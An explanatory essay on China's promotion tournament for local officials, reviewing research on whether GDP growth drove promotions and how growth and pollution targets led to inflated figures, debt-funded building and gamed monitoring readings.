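# Promoting Chinese officials for GDP growth: a case of optimizing a proxy

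## The promotion tournament: how it works and whether growth decided careers

China has five levels of government: the centre, provinces, prefectures, counties and townships. A prefecture is usually a city together with the counties around it. Each place has two leaders, a Communist Party secretary and a less powerful head of government, such as a governor or mayor. The level above appoints local leaders, evaluates them and decides where they go next, and residents have no direct say. Officials who make their careers in this system are usually called cadres in English.

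Until the late 1970s, promotion depended mostly on a cadre's political record. In December 1978 the party leadership replaced class struggle with economic development as its main task, and economic results became one of the main criteria for promotion. In the early 1980s the leadership introduced fixed terms and age limits and encouraged older officials to retire. In 1984 it decided that each level should manage only the appointments directly below it, so a province could choose the leaders of its own prefectures and make them compete for promotion.

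China's economy grew by nearly 10 per cent a year for almost three decades. In many poor countries local government stands in the way of business, and researchers wanted to know why Chinese local governments pursued growth so eagerly. The economist Li-An Zhou (2007) gave an influential answer in *中国地方官员的晋升锦标赛模式研究* (roughly, "A study of the promotion tournament among China's local officials"). In a promotion tournament, superiors compare officials of the same rank on a measure they have set, and promote the winners. From the 1980s the main measure was growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a place produces. Zhou thought the tournament caused much of China's growth and much of the harm that came with it, including pollution and neglected public services.

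GDP growth was the contest's proxy, or measurable substitute, for good local government, which is hard to measure. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that a measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once people are rewarded according to the measure. Researchers have argued since 2005 over whether Chinese officials were actually rewarded for growth.

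### Rank, not score

Zhou took the idea of a tournament from labour economics, where Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen had analysed it in 1981. In a tournament, only the order of finish counts. A mayor whose city grows by 9 per cent loses to a rival at 10 per cent but beats one at 8. Ranking cancels out shared luck, since a national boom lifts every contestant's growth without changing anyone's place. The superior can also credibly promise the prize, because the higher post has to be filled anyway and he gives up nothing extra by rewarding the winner with it.

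That credibility matters to Zhou because of a rival theory, "federalism, Chinese style", in which local governments promoted growth because they kept part of the tax revenue it produced. The centre kept rewriting those revenue-sharing deals in its own favour, and in 1994 it replaced them with a system that sent much more of the money to Beijing. Yet local enthusiasm for growth did not noticeably fade. Zhou concluded that careers were a more basic motive for officials than revenue.

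Contests of this kind were older than the reforms. During the Great Leap Forward of the late 1950s, provinces competed with ever wilder claims about their grain output. What changed after 1978 was the measure. Zhou gave five conditions for a tournament to work, and thought that reform-era China met them unusually well:

1. Superiors must control appointments. In China they do, at every level.
2. Both sides must be able to see an objective measure. Officials who have to guess at a superior's taste do not know what to work for. GDP growth fitted, as did tax revenue and export earnings.
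3. Results must be separable and comparable. Even under central planning each Chinese province had a fairly complete economy of its own, and local governments everywhere do much the same work. The Soviet Union organised its economy by industry, which made regions hard to compare.
4. Officials must be able to affect the result. Chinese local leaders control permits, land, loan guarantees and preferential policies.
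5. Contestants must find it hard to collude, for instance by all agreeing to take things easy. The gap between promotion and staying put is so large that anyone would be tempted to break such a pact.

Zhou thought the incentive to compete would be much weaker for American governors than for Chinese officials. Voters may well compare their state's taxes with a neighbour's, but they want many different things, and a governor cannot set taxes without the legislature.

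Two further features made the Chinese contest harsh. First, it works by elimination. A county head who is not promoted cannot compete among mayors in the next round, and because of the age limits there may be no second chance. Second, for a long time an official who lost a post had few good prospects outside government. The contest also repeats at each level of the hierarchy. Provincial leaders who need growth make their prefectures compete, and the prefectures do the same to their counties. Zhou uses this to explain why growth targets rise with each step down.

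### Why reward growth alone

A local government also runs schools and clinics, inspects mines and polices polluters, and few of these duties produce a yearly figure as convenient as GDP. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom had worked out in 1991 that when superiors measure and reward only some duties, people shift effort to those duties from the others, which economists call the multitask problem. The standard remedy is to keep incentives weak, so that people spread a modest effort across all their duties instead of favouring one. Companies usually do this for complicated jobs, so Zhou had to explain why the Chinese state gave its officials strong incentives instead.

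Zhou's answer is that weak incentives are enough only when something else keeps officials working. Chinese local leaders have wide discretion and face little check from local courts, press or assemblies. The superiors who supervise them know little about what happens locally, and the residents and businesses who know a great deal cannot remove them. Zhou expected that if superiors stopped tying promotion to any hard number, officials would use their discretion to idle or take bribes. The growth contest at least pushed them to use it productively. He accepted that the contest would distort effort and produce vanity projects, but called it the lesser of two evils.

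A small example, which is not Zhou's own, makes the trade-off exact. Suppose an official willingly gives T units of effort and splits them equally between growth and unmeasured services. Count a unit of growth as worth 1 and a unit of services as worth w. Without any reward, the public gets

(T/2) × 1 + (T/2) × w = (T/2)(1 + w).

Now let the superior reward growth alone. The official works harder, giving T + 1 units, and puts all of it into growth, so the public gets T + 1. The reward helps when

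T + 1 > (T/2)(1 + w), which simplifies to w < 1 + 2/T.

For a fairly diligent official, with T = 2, the reward helps the public only while w is below 2. If services are worth three times as much as growth (w = 3), the public's benefit falls from 4 to 3. If the official is inclined to shirk, with T = 0.4, the reward helps while w is below 6, and at w = 3 the benefit rises from 0.8 to 1.4. The case for rewarding growth alone therefore depends heavily on a low opinion of what officials would do unprompted. Zhou held that opinion, given how little anyone could supervise them.

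The other quantity, w, changes over time. Zhou wrote that the tournament substitutes GDP for residents' own wishes, and that this was reasonable while most people lacked adequate food and clothing, because most of them wanted higher income. As incomes rise, people want more varied things, and GDP becomes a worse proxy for what they want. In the example, w rises gradually, and at some point the same contest begins to do harm even though no official has changed behaviour.

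The example favors the tournament by assuming that effort aimed at growth produces real growth, when officials may put some of that effort into inflating the reported figures. It also assumes that higher growth improves an official's chance of promotion.

### Did growth decide promotion?

The founding evidence comes from Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou's *Political turnover and economic performance* (2005), which followed the top leaders of China's provinces from 1979 to 1995. When a province's economy did better, its leaders were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose office. Average growth over a leader's whole tenure predicted these outcomes better than growth in a single year. Turnover was high enough for a contest. By a count that Zhou cites, 344 party secretaries and governors served in 28 provinces between 1979 and 2002; 25.9 per cent of them were promoted and 41.6 per cent left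 their main posts.

Later studies of the provinces have mostly contradicted Li and Zhou's finding that growth raised the chance of promotion. Ran Tao, Fubing Su and co-authors (2010) re-ran the analysis for 1980–1995 and 1979–2002 and found no significant effect. In a 2012 follow-up, Su, Tao and others argued that errors in how Li and Zhou had coded some key variables were enough to overturn the result. Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu (2012) studied rank within the party's Central Committee from 1982 to 2002 and also found no significant effect of growth. Their work is a main reference for the view that factional ties decide careers at the top. *Meritocracy or Patronage?* (Su and Tao 2024) extended the provincial data to cover 1978 to 2020 and found that having worked with a central leader raised the chance of promotion, while economic performance did not.

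Zhou (2022), in *Promotion Tournaments*, a Chinese-language review of the field, answered the 2010 critique, partly by disputing its definition of promotion. Tao and colleagues had counted a governor's move to a post as vice-minister in Beijing as a sideways step. Zhou objected that by the same logic a vice-minister who becomes a vice-governor has been demoted, which no Chinese official would accept. He also pointed out that his critics had reproduced one of his results with their own data when they found that a leader's growth relative to the predecessor's did predict promotion. The effect vanished only after they adjusted the predecessor's record for national growth as well. Zhou saw no reason to think that superiors use this more complicated measure. That is fair, but nobody has shown that they use his simpler one either, and a finding that depends on such choices is not strong.

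Ruixue Jia, Masayuki Kudamatsu and David Seim (2015) found that growth by itself had no significant effect on the promotion of provincial leaders from 1993 to 2009, but that connections and growth reinforced each other. A good growth record seems to have helped leaders who already had connections.

The evidence is more favourable for cities, though it depends on the decade. Mei and Zhai (2018), in *Is Performance-Based Promotion Sustainable?*, studied 124 mayors of 16 large cities that rank just below provinces, from 1982 to 2011. Of these, 38 were promoted, 49 moved sideways and 37 retired or took honorary posts. Over the thirty years, growth relative to the other cities had no significant link with promotion. The link was positive but weak in 1982–1991, clear in 1992–2001, and slightly negative and insignificant in 2002–2011. The samples are small, and when Mei and Zhai used one record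 per mayor instead of one per year, the link in 1992–2001 fell just short of significance.

Their explanation is that in the 1980s only a few mayors had worked out that growth could make a career. In the 1990s many had, and superiors rewarded those who were best at producing it. By the 2000s every mayor was pursuing growth, rates across the 16 cities had converged, and superiors could no longer use the figure to tell who was good. If that is right, a missing correlation in recent data could equally mean that growth had stopped mattering to officials or that they had all learned to pursue it.

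Luo and Qin (2021), in *China's Local Political Turnover in the Twenty-First Century*, used a much larger sample, the party secretaries and mayors of China's prefectures from 2000 to 2018. They estimate that an extra percentage point of growth in a given year raised a leader's chance of promotion that year by only about 0.1 percentage points. Growth of 17 per cent instead of 10, a large difference in their data, would raise it by about 0.7 points, compared with an average yearly chance of roughly one in nine. When secretaries and mayors are pooled, the estimate is only marginally significant.

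The result is firmer for party secretaries than for mayors, many of whom move up when the secretary of their own city leaves. Party secretaries' chances of promotion fell when nearby cities in the same province grew fast, while growth in cities across the provincial border made no difference. This looks very like a tournament, since nearly all secretaries make their careers within one province and their rivals are there. Luo and Qin also report that the mechanism changed after late 2013, when the party told its personnel departments to stop judging cadres simply by GDP.

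In *Replicating the literature on meritocratic promotion in China*, Wiebe (2021) used his own data on prefecture leaders and found no correlation between growth and promotion. *The Limits of Meritocracy*, which studies enforcement of the One Child Policy instead of growth, suggests one way a contest could run as designed and still pick the wrong people. Mayors who reported good enforcement results were more likely to be promoted, but a measure of the same results that mayors could not manipulate did not predict promotion. The paper concludes that the government wanted to promote on merit but trusted the reports too much because it underestimated how hard they were to verify.

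The evidence that growth helped careers is strongest for county leaders. Pierre Landry, Xiaobo Lü and Haiyan Duan (2018) compared three levels of government from 1999 to 2007 and found that performance mattered more at lower ranks. *Does Performance Competition Impact China's Leadership Behaviour?* (Pang, Keng and Zhang 2023) summarizes their effect as significant for counties but not for prefectures or provinces. Zhou adds that growth in tax revenue, rather than GDP growth, also helped prefecture leaders. Wiebe's re-analysis also finds an effect only in counties, with none for provinces even in the years Li and Zhou studied. Shuo Chen and Zhitao Zhu (2022) found that a better economic ranking raised a county party secretary's chances of promotion between 2000 and 2007, and that tax revenue counted for more than GDP. Performance plausibly matters more at lower ranks because county leaders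 have yet to prove their competence, whereas candidates to run a province already have, so loyalty becomes the scarcer quality.

So the premise is best supported for county leaders from about 1999 to 2007. It probably held for big-city mayors in the 1990s and may hold weakly for prefecture party secretaries between 2000 and 2013. For provincial leaders, the balance of evidence is against it in every period. None of these studies establishes whether growth caused promotions. As Zhou concedes, researchers have mostly established correlations, and superiors may send their favourites to places that were about to grow anyway.

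### Would belief in the contest be enough?

How hard officials work for growth depends on whether they expect it to help their careers, and that expectation could be stronger than the facts warrant. Zhou relies on this point in his review. He argues that critics have confused the theory, which is about how competition for promotion shapes behaviour, with one correlation. As evidence of what officials believed, he cites an anonymous 1998 survey of 121 prefecture-rank officials at the Central Party School. Asked what mattered most for promotion, 52.1 per cent put their record of achievements first, 21.5 per cent luck or opportunity, and 18.2 per cent connections. He also asks why anyone would risk falsifying GDP figures that did nothing for a career. The survey is suggestive, but it dates from the decade in which the link between growth and promotion was strongest, and "achievements" covers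 more than growth.

Zhou also suggests that officials might compete for rank out of pride or concern for their reputation, even where promotion depends only loosely on rank, much as most runners in a race try hard without hope of a medal. He cites an experiment by Gary Charness and Daniela Grieco in which people did better at creative tasks when the experimenters ranked them, although everyone got the same pay.

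Pang and colleagues tested whether the prospect of promotion makes officials work harder. They reasoned that, if it does, officials should try hardest when a higher post is just within reach, and less hard when they are safely ahead or hopelessly behind. They sorted the party secretaries of prefectures from 2000 to 2015 into those three groups by growth ranking. They measured effort by the share of the budget spent on infrastructure and, from 2006, by the scale of borrowing through companies that local governments had set up for the purpose. Secretaries on the margin of promotion did not spend or borrow significantly more than the others. The number of vacancies per candidate made no difference either. In interviews, officials said that performance could help but had never been the only route to promotion.

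This is a serious problem for the version of the theory in which officials calculate their odds at each vacancy, but less so for the looser version, in which they push for growth because they believe a good ranking always helps or because they hate coming last. Such officials would push equally hard in all three groups, so comparing the groups would not detect their effort. Infrastructure budgets and debt are also rough measures of effort.

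Officials' belief that growth won promotions could therefore have been enough to pull their effort toward growth, and away from whatever superiors did not measure, even in places where growth did little for careers. Belief alone probably could not have done this indefinitely. Zhou himself says that competition for rank would not survive if everyone could see that connections or bribes decided promotions, so some officials who delivered growth had to be promoted. This may have happened often enough in the counties, and in the cities of the 1990s, to sustain the belief. Mei and Zhai add that by the 2000s growth had also become the safe choice, because a mayor was less likely to fail and be blamed for building another industrial park than for experimenting in some other field of policy.

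## Growth targets, false figures and growth bought with debt

Each year the central government announces a target for GDP growth, and each five-year plan contains a longer-term one. Provinces, prefectures and counties then announce their own. These targets have been guidelines, not orders, since the end of central planning. Even so, each level has usually set a higher target than the level above it, a pattern called top-down amplification.

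In the plans for 2006–2010 the national target was 7.5 per cent a year. Provincial targets averaged 10.15 per cent and reached 13, and even the least ambitious province aimed a point above Beijing. These figures come from Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Target Setting in Tournaments*, a team that includes Li-An Zhou. Their averages of annual targets, in per cent, show a similar step between provinces and prefectures until about 2012:

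| Year | National target | Provincial average | Prefecture average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 7.0 | 9.7 | 12.1 |
| 2008 | 8.0 | 11.0 | 13.5 |
| 2011 | 8.0 | 11.0 | 13.7 |
| 2013 | 7.5 | 10.8 | 12.3 |
| 2015 | 7.0 | 8.3 | 8.7 |

### Why targets rise on the way down

Li and colleagues explain the pattern with a version of Zhou's tournament in which growth improves an official's odds without guaranteeing promotion. Each official has a score, and the chance of promotion is that score divided by the sum of everyone's scores. In a simple case, the score is growth minus the target their superior set.

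Suppose two mayors achieve growth of 10 and 9 per cent, and each is scored on how far growth exceeds the province's target. If the target is 6, their scores are 4 and 3, and the faster mayor has a 57 per cent chance of promotion (4/7). If the target is 8, the scores are 2 and 1, and the chance rises to 67 per cent (2/3). With the higher target, the same one-point lead improves a mayor's chance of promotion more, so both mayors have reason to work harder.

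The superior cannot raise the target forever, because officials can give up. With k equally matched contestants, each has a 1/k chance of a promotion worth V. If effort x costs ½cx², competing is worthwhile only while

V/k ≥ ½cx².

Once the target has pushed effort up to this limit, raising the target further makes some officials stop trying, and average effort falls. The superior's best target therefore brings effort exactly to the limit. The limit is higher when fewer officials compete, because each has a better chance of winning. China has 31 provinces, a typical province has 10 or 11 prefectures, and a typical prefecture has eight or nine counties. Each contest has fewer officials at lower levels, so each superior can demand more than the one above.

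The model gets the direction right, but in this simple form it does not produce nearly enough amplification. If superiors at both levels use the same scoring rule, its equations imply that provincial targets exceed the national one by

(y/2) × (1/k − 1/n),

where y is the growth rate, n the number of provinces and k the number of prefectures in each. With growth of 10 per cent, 31 provinces and 10 prefectures, that is about a third of a percentage point. The actual gap in 2006–2010 was more than two and a half points. Li and colleagues do find lower targets in provinces with more contestants, by about 0.13 points for each additional major city, but the effect is too small to be certain of when they count all cities. The model also assumes that growth helps win promotion, which is itself in dispute.

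Provinces probably also have simpler motives for setting targets above Beijing's. *Taming Cycles* (Chang, Wang and Xiong, 2025) points out that a province aiming for 7 per cent when Beijing expects 6 has a margin for error, and puts pressure on its cities to aim for at least 7. The economist David Yang, in a published comment on the paper, asks what then stops targets from rising ever higher. He infers that missing their own targets must do officials real political harm, though nobody has measured that harm and many places miss their targets every year.

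Chang and colleagues found that local governments tended to raise their targets after beating them but were slow to lower them after falling short. As a result, local targets stayed too high for years when growth slowed after 2010. Yang thinks these problems would probably persist if the government set targets for something other than GDP.

The gap between provincial and national targets has since narrowed a great deal. SHIO's *What can we learn from China's provincial-level GDP targets?* (2026), a column from the business news service Yicai Global, weights provinces by the size of their economies. It finds that provincial targets exceeded the national one by an average of 0.67 percentage points over the past decade, but by only 0.25 in 2025, when the provincial average was 5.25 per cent and the national target was 5. The provinces cut their average to 5.0 per cent for 2026. Shortly before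 Beijing announced the 2026 national target, the column predicted one of 4.5 to 4.75 per cent. Even with lower targets, 16 of the 31 provinces missed theirs in 2025.

### False figures

An official who is about to miss a target can report a false figure, and some have. According to Kefan Chen's *Growth at the Margin* (2025), the governor of Liaoning admitted in 2017 that the province had inflated its fiscal revenue and GDP by more than 20 per cent between 2011 and 2014. Binhai New Area in Tianjin cut its reported GDP from over a trillion yuan to 665 billion, partly by removing inflated data. Inner Mongolia also admitted to inflating its GDP. In 2021 inspectors held 278 people accountable for statistical violations and found that some local governments had forced companies to inflate their reports by 20 per cent.

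To find out how common this is, researchers subtract each place's growth target from its reported growth and look for bunching, which means too many results at or just above the target and too few just below it. By chance, narrow misses should be about as common as narrow successes. *GDP Management to Meet or Beat Growth Targets* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2014), a preliminary draft, applied this test to data from 2002 to 2012. Among prefectures, 118 results were on target or just above it and only 12 were just below. Among provinces, the counts were 17 and 4. Results a full point above target were also unusually common compared with results 0.9 points above, as if officials had rounded up to make their success look better.

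Officials had good reason to care whether they met their growth targets. Chen found that city party secretaries who missed the target had an average promotion rate below 5 per cent, compared with above 10 per cent for those who met it. This is only a correlation, as in the other studies of promotion.

Bunching shows that officials wanted to reach the target, but not how they reached it. A mayor who expects in September to fall short could start building a road or, in January, falsify the figure. Lv and colleagues tried to separate real growth from falsification by predicting each province's growth from changes in electricity use, freight and bank lending. Li Keqiang, who later became premier, told an American ambassador in 2007 that he trusted these three indicators more than GDP. The predicted part of growth showed no clear break at the target, while the unexplained remainder showed a sharp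 break at zero, which Lv and colleagues take in their draft as strong evidence of falsification.

That conclusion is too strong. The three indicators explained only about 9 per cent of the variation in growth, so the remainder includes a great deal of real activity as well as any false reporting. A remainder of zero also means that growth matched the prediction, which is different from meeting the target. The draft's other results suggest that some of the effort was real, because bunching was clearer in provinces where government spending or bank lending had risen sharply.

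Chen has better evidence, from two decades of data on more than 300 cities. There were 56 per cent more growth results exactly on target than a smooth distribution would contain, and 103 per cent more in a slightly wider band. A stricter calculation lowers these figures to 38 and 54 per cent. Among manufacturing companies in those cities, sales and stocks of unsold goods jumped where the city had only just met its target, but so did energy use and pollution. The environment ministry collects the energy and pollution figures separately, and companies have less reason to inflate them. Chen estimates that most of the jump in output was real production and that perhaps 10 to 15 per cent may have been falsified.

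This estimate covers only what manufacturers reported. It would miss any changes a statistics office made to the city's total, as well as false figures for farming, construction and services. It also varies widely by industry. For general equipment makers, energy and pollution explain at most about a third of the jump. Still, the estimate is a strong reason not to treat all bunching as fraud.

National statisticians do not simply add up local reports, so inflated local figures do not by themselves show that China's national growth figure is too high. In the first half of 2014, the provinces' combined GDP was 12.6 per cent above the national figure, partly because provinces counted some output twice. Luis Martínez (2022), whose work Yang summarises, compared reported growth with satellite measurements of growth in night-time light. Reported growth exceeded growth in light by more in autocracies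 than in democracies, and China's overstatement was among the largest.

Kenneth Rogoff, in another comment on Chang and colleagues, doubts that an economy close to deflation can be growing by 5 per cent a year. SHIO's columnist disagrees, citing Federal Reserve economists who concluded that the official figures have not recently overstated growth. The Federal Reserve work carries more weight than the columnist's own opinion, because the column appears on a Chinese government website and Rogoff says that China currently bans people from questioning the official statistics.

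Local falsification seems to be declining. Gong, Shen and Chen (2025), in *Target-based GDP manipulation*, found that prefectures' reported growth bunched just above their targets, but less so over time. They attribute the change to softer targets and to superiors giving less weight to economic performance. A target of "around 5 per cent" presumably gives officials a less exact threshold to clear. The national statistics bureau has also had companies send their data directly to its headquarters, bypassing local governments.

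### Growth bought with debt

Officials can also reach a target with real activity that nobody needs. GDP counts goods when companies produce them, even if they end up in a warehouse, and a bridge when workers build it, even if few people will cross it. Local governments keep a reserve of infrastructure projects that they can start midyear. China's accounting rules let them count part of a project's value during construction, so even a late start can raise that year's growth.

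Paying for such projects is harder, because a local government's regular budget is fixed at the start of the year. The extra money comes from land sales and debt. The state owns all urban land, and local governments are the only sellers. During the 2008 financial crisis, Beijing let local governments borrow outside their official budgets through companies called local government financing vehicles. Many kept borrowing this way after Beijing told them to cut back. Local government debt, including that of these companies, rose from about 42 per cent of GDP in 2015 to nearly 69 per cent in 2022.

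Chang and colleagues measured how much of this activity came from pressure to meet targets. They compared places with similar growth but different targets, so that one had fallen further short than another. A shortfall of one percentage point went with:

- extra infrastructure investment of about 0.4 per cent of GDP, in provinces from 2004 to 2022;
- extra land sales of about 0.07 per cent of GDP, in cities;
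- extra debt of about 0.76 per cent of GDP, in cities from 2015 to 2022.

Debt rose by more than infrastructure spending, probably because cities also subsidised companies and because some projects served corrupt officials. After allowing for the size of the gap, provinces that hit their targets exactly had increased infrastructure investment by about 1.25 per cent of GDP more than others, so some of the bunching came from actual construction.

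Target pressure may not have caused all of this. Local leaders choose their own targets, and one who likes to build may set a high target and borrow heavily for that reason. Chang and colleagues found similar results when they measured the shortfall using the previous year's growth, which rules out some forms of reverse causation but not this explanation. Rogoff finds the overall argument convincing but sees room for further work on cause and effect.

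Chang and colleagues estimate that over-ambitious targets added 14 per cent of GDP to local debt between 2011 and 2019. The average city target exceeded national growth in each of those years, by 18.4 points in total, and multiplying that by 0.76 gives 14.0. They call this estimate conservative because their method cannot detect borrowing common to all cities. But it could also be too high. The 0.76 comes from debt data that begin only in 2015. It also describes how cities responded to gaps between their targets and their own reported growth, whereas the 18.4 points use national growth. Local growth figures tended to be higher, which would make the gaps smaller. The 14 per cent is best read as a rough sign that the added debt was large.

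### Did GDP stop tracking prosperity?

If officials were buying growth of little value, GDP should have become a worse guide to how well companies and households were doing. Chang and colleagues tested this by comparing 2002–2008, when China easily beat its national targets, with 2011–2019, when growth stayed very close to them. They estimated how strongly local GDP growth went together with three other measures:

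| Measure | 2002–2008 | 2011–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue growth of listed companies | 1.771 | −0.065 |
| Growth in retail sales | 0.895 | 0.060 |
| Productivity | 0.160 | 0.038 |

In the earlier period, each additional percentage point of provincial growth was associated with 1.8 points more revenue growth for companies based there and 0.9 points more retail growth. The productivity figure is in standard deviations, so its size can't be compared with the other two. In the later period, none of the three associations was distinguishable from zero.

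This may well be Goodhart's law, but the evidence is weaker than the table suggests because each estimate has a wide margin of error. If we treat the two periods as independent, the published figures imply a fall of about 2.1 standard errors for company revenue, 1.6 for retail sales and 1.0 for productivity. The usual threshold for ruling out chance is about 2. The fact that all three fell adds some support, but only the result for company revenue is reasonably firm by itself.

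A statistical effect could explain part of the decline. If growth rates became more alike, as Mei and Zhai found among large cities, errors in the GDP figures would account for more of the remaining differences and weaken any measured link. For example, if the errors have a standard deviation of one point and the standard deviation of true growth rates shrinks from two points to one, the measured link falls from 4/5 of its true strength to 1/2. That would reduce the retail figure from 0.895 to about 0.56, still far above 0.060, so the effect would have to be much larger to explain the whole decline.

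The 2008 stimulus is a more serious alternative explanation. The central government launched a four-trillion-yuan programme that left heavy industry with far more capacity than it could use, and other studies found that the resulting debt crowded out private investment. Those effects lasted into the 2010s, and they began with a national decision in an emergency rather than with mayors trying to meet targets. Targets may still have prolonged the damage, since local borrowing kept growing after the stimulus ended.

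Diminishing returns would also have weakened the link even if officials had not been competing. A city's first motorway helps its companies more than its fifth. Rogoff considers diminishing returns China's most fundamental problem, and thinks real estate matters even more than infrastructure. He and Yuanchen Yang found that real estate and infrastructure together accounted for over 30 per cent of demand in recent years, and that much of the building was in smaller cities, many of them losing population. High targets gave local governments a reason to keep building there after returns had fallen, so this explanation partly overlaps with that of Chang and colleagues. Wendy Edelberg, another economist in the published discussion, suggested that some returns might be slow to arrive.

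False figures could also have weakened the link, but they are hard to distinguish from real but wasteful growth. David Yang asks how much of the over-reporting that researchers have detected was actually growth of this kind. An empty housing estate gives off little light at night, so researchers who compare reported growth with satellite images could mistake its construction for false reporting. Chen's estimate comes closest to an answer, and it suggests that in manufacturing most of the extra output existed. Better statistics can expose output that a factory invented, but they will still correctly include goods that it made and nobody wanted.

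## What GDP left out, and attempts to change how officials are judged

GDP leaves out much of what residents want from a local government. It includes the money spent on building a school but not how much the children learn, and it does not subtract the damage when a factory pollutes a river. An official competing on growth therefore had little reason to improve teaching or prevent pollution.

### Services and pollution under the growth contest

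In 1998 the central government said it would shift public money from construction towards education, health care and welfare. It relied on local governments to do this, and Zhou reports that the share of spending that went to education, science and health fell between 1998 and 2005. He explains that such spending takes years to raise growth, while officials care about growth during their own terms. The fall fits his theory but is weak evidence for it, because a national share can fall for many reasons and Zhou does not compare officials who had a lot to gain from growth with those who had little.

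He makes a similar argument about coal mines. Some local governments shielded mines that broke safety rules because they thought strict inspection would reduce growth and tax revenue. From the mid-1990s Beijing took several inspection agencies out of local leaders' direct control, but the leaders still had enough local resources to pressure the agencies.

In *Incentives and Outcomes*, Wu, Deng and colleagues (2013) studied city spending from 2000 to 2009. Spending on environmental infrastructure visibly helped the environment, yet cities strongly favoured transport. Transport investment was associated with faster GDP growth and higher land prices, whereas environmental spending was at best unrelated to a leader's chance of promotion. These are correlations, and cities may have spent more on transport because they were growing and needed more roads.

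A stronger test needs officials whose career incentives changed for reasons unrelated to pollution. *Pollution for Promotion* (Jia 2013) uses reshuffles of the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group that decides the promotion of provincial leaders. A governor gained a connection when a former colleague joined the committee. Jia's work with Kudamatsu and Seim had suggested that growth helps the careers of connected leaders most, so a new connection should make growth more valuable to the governor. Jia compared each governor before and after he gained a connection, using data from 30 provinces from 1993 to 2010. This rules out the explanation that Beijing had sent connected governors to dirtier provinces.

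Industrial water pollution was about 12 per cent higher under connected governors. Jia measured it by chemical oxygen demand, the amount of oxygen needed to break down the pollutants in the water. Pollution per unit of GDP was also about 9 per cent higher, so the increase came from dirtier production as well as higher output. The estimate for sulphur dioxide, an air pollutant, was 8 per cent but too imprecise to rely on. As another check, Jia looked at droughts, which make hydropower scarce. They raised the use of coal-fired power by about 4 per cent in general and by about 9 per cent under connected governors.

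A friend in the top leadership might also protect a polluting governor from punishment, or send him money for new factories. Jia found no sign of protection and concluded that central transfers could not explain all her results. Few governors gained or lost connections, which limits the precision of any such study. The published version, Jia (2025), also finds the effect in satellite data, which governors cannot alter.

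### What happened when water quality became a target

In 2003 the central government began to consider water quality when promoting officials. The five-year plan for 2006–2010 required a 10 per cent cut in COD emissions, and leaders who missed their targets risked a formal demerit or dismissal.

Provincial borders were a good place to test whether this worked, because a province could let its pollution flow downstream to a neighbour. *Pollution Control Effort at China's River Borders* (Kahn, Li and Zhao, 2013) compared border stations with stations inside provinces, using 499 stations from 2004 to 2010. The American Economic Association's summary of the published version, *Why does water pollution get worse at political boundaries?* (2015), reports that COD at the borders averaged 12.6 milligrams per litre before the reform, about 70 per cent more than inside provinces. Afterwards it fell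 by about 2 milligrams per litre more at the borders than elsewhere. Petroleum, mercury and phenol are more dangerous to health, but superiors did not judge officials on them, and their levels did not improve significantly at the borders.

Petroleum pollution, which was not targeted, also declined. Its average across all the stations fell by more than half between 2004 and 2010, but it did not fall faster at the borders, where the new incentive was strongest.

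The evidence that the fall in COD was real is mixed. In the 2013 draft, biochemical oxygen demand, a closely related measure of organic pollution, did not improve significantly more at the borders, which is odd if factories there were discharging less waste. Dissolved oxygen did rise significantly more at the borders. Kahn and colleagues read this as a deterioration, but more dissolved oxygen normally means cleaner water, so the rise supports their main finding. They wrote that they trusted the readings because the central government ran the stations.

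Lin, Sun and Zhao (2018), in *Environmental Protection for Bureaucratic Promotion*, say instead that local environmental bureaus operated the monitoring stations and took samples once a month. Beijing extended water-quality reviews of provincial governors in stages, so they compared rivers already under review with rivers that were not. Again, water quality improved only on the pollutants included in the review. Because local bureaus ran the stations, they repeated the analysis with automatic stations, which test the water every four hours and publish the results immediately, and found an improvement of similar size.

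Lin and colleagues also found that the reviews reduced annual deaths from digestive cancer by 7 per cent. Superiors did not judge officials on cancer deaths, so nobody had a career reason to falsify the figures, which makes this some of the best evidence of a real benefit. The size of the effect deserves some caution, because cancers usually take many years to develop and the data end in 2012. The reviews also lowered county growth rates by 6.7 per cent, for example from 10 per cent to about 9.3 per cent. Lin and colleagues calculate that each life saved cost far more than the usual estimates of a life's value.

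The high cost may be partly due to where officials chose to act. A monitoring station detects pollution from a factory just upstream but misses pollution from one just downstream. *Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2020) compared polluting factories on either side of the stations. Those immediately upstream emitted over 57 per cent less COD than those immediately downstream, but were also over 24 per cent less productive, largely because officials had made them invest in cleaning equipment that added nothing to output.

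The location of the stations does not explain the productivity gap. The environment ministry had mostly chosen the sites in the 1990s on hydrological grounds, before the readings affected officials' careers. The gap appeared only after 2003, mainly in cities whose leaders still had a prospect of promotion, and it did not exist in industries that don't pollute. Upstream factories also paid higher emission fees, although they emitted less. The gap was particularly large around automatic stations. He and colleagues infer that officials had been altering the readings at manual stations, and had to clean up the factories where automatic stations prevented this.

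China's rivers still became much cleaner. Between 2002 and 2007 the average water-quality reading improved by more than 0.6 of a grade on a six-grade scale, and industrial COD emissions began to fall nationally after 2003. The target led to this clean-up, but officials concentrated it where the stations would detect it. People living just below a station benefited less, and the money spent upstream might have removed more pollution elsewhere. Water regulation from 2000 to 2007 cost more than 800 billion yuan, according to an estimate by He and colleagues.

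### Air readings and the poverty deadline

The evidence for false readings is clearest for air pollution. In the early 2010s the central government automated monitoring, starting on different days in different cities. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared readings just before and after the change in 654 tests. Reported levels of PM10, particles small enough to inhale, immediately rose by 35 per cent and stayed higher.

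The air cannot have suddenly become that much dirtier on the day of each switch. If the automatic readings were right, the earlier ones showed only about 74 per cent of the true level (1/1.35). The American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022) attributes the difference to under-reporting by city officials. Online searches for face masks and air filters rose after the switch, so the false readings had probably left people less protected than they wanted to be.

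The problem continued after monitoring was automated. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that after the central government handed the stations to private operators in 2016, reported air quality kept improving while satellite measurements stayed flat. They trace part of the difference to business ties between cities and the operators.

Wu and Cao found that county leaders who reduced air pollution were more likely to be promoted, but found no such link for the party secretaries of prefectures or provinces. The evidence that growth helped careers is also strongest for counties, so superiors may reward measured performance of any kind mainly at that level.

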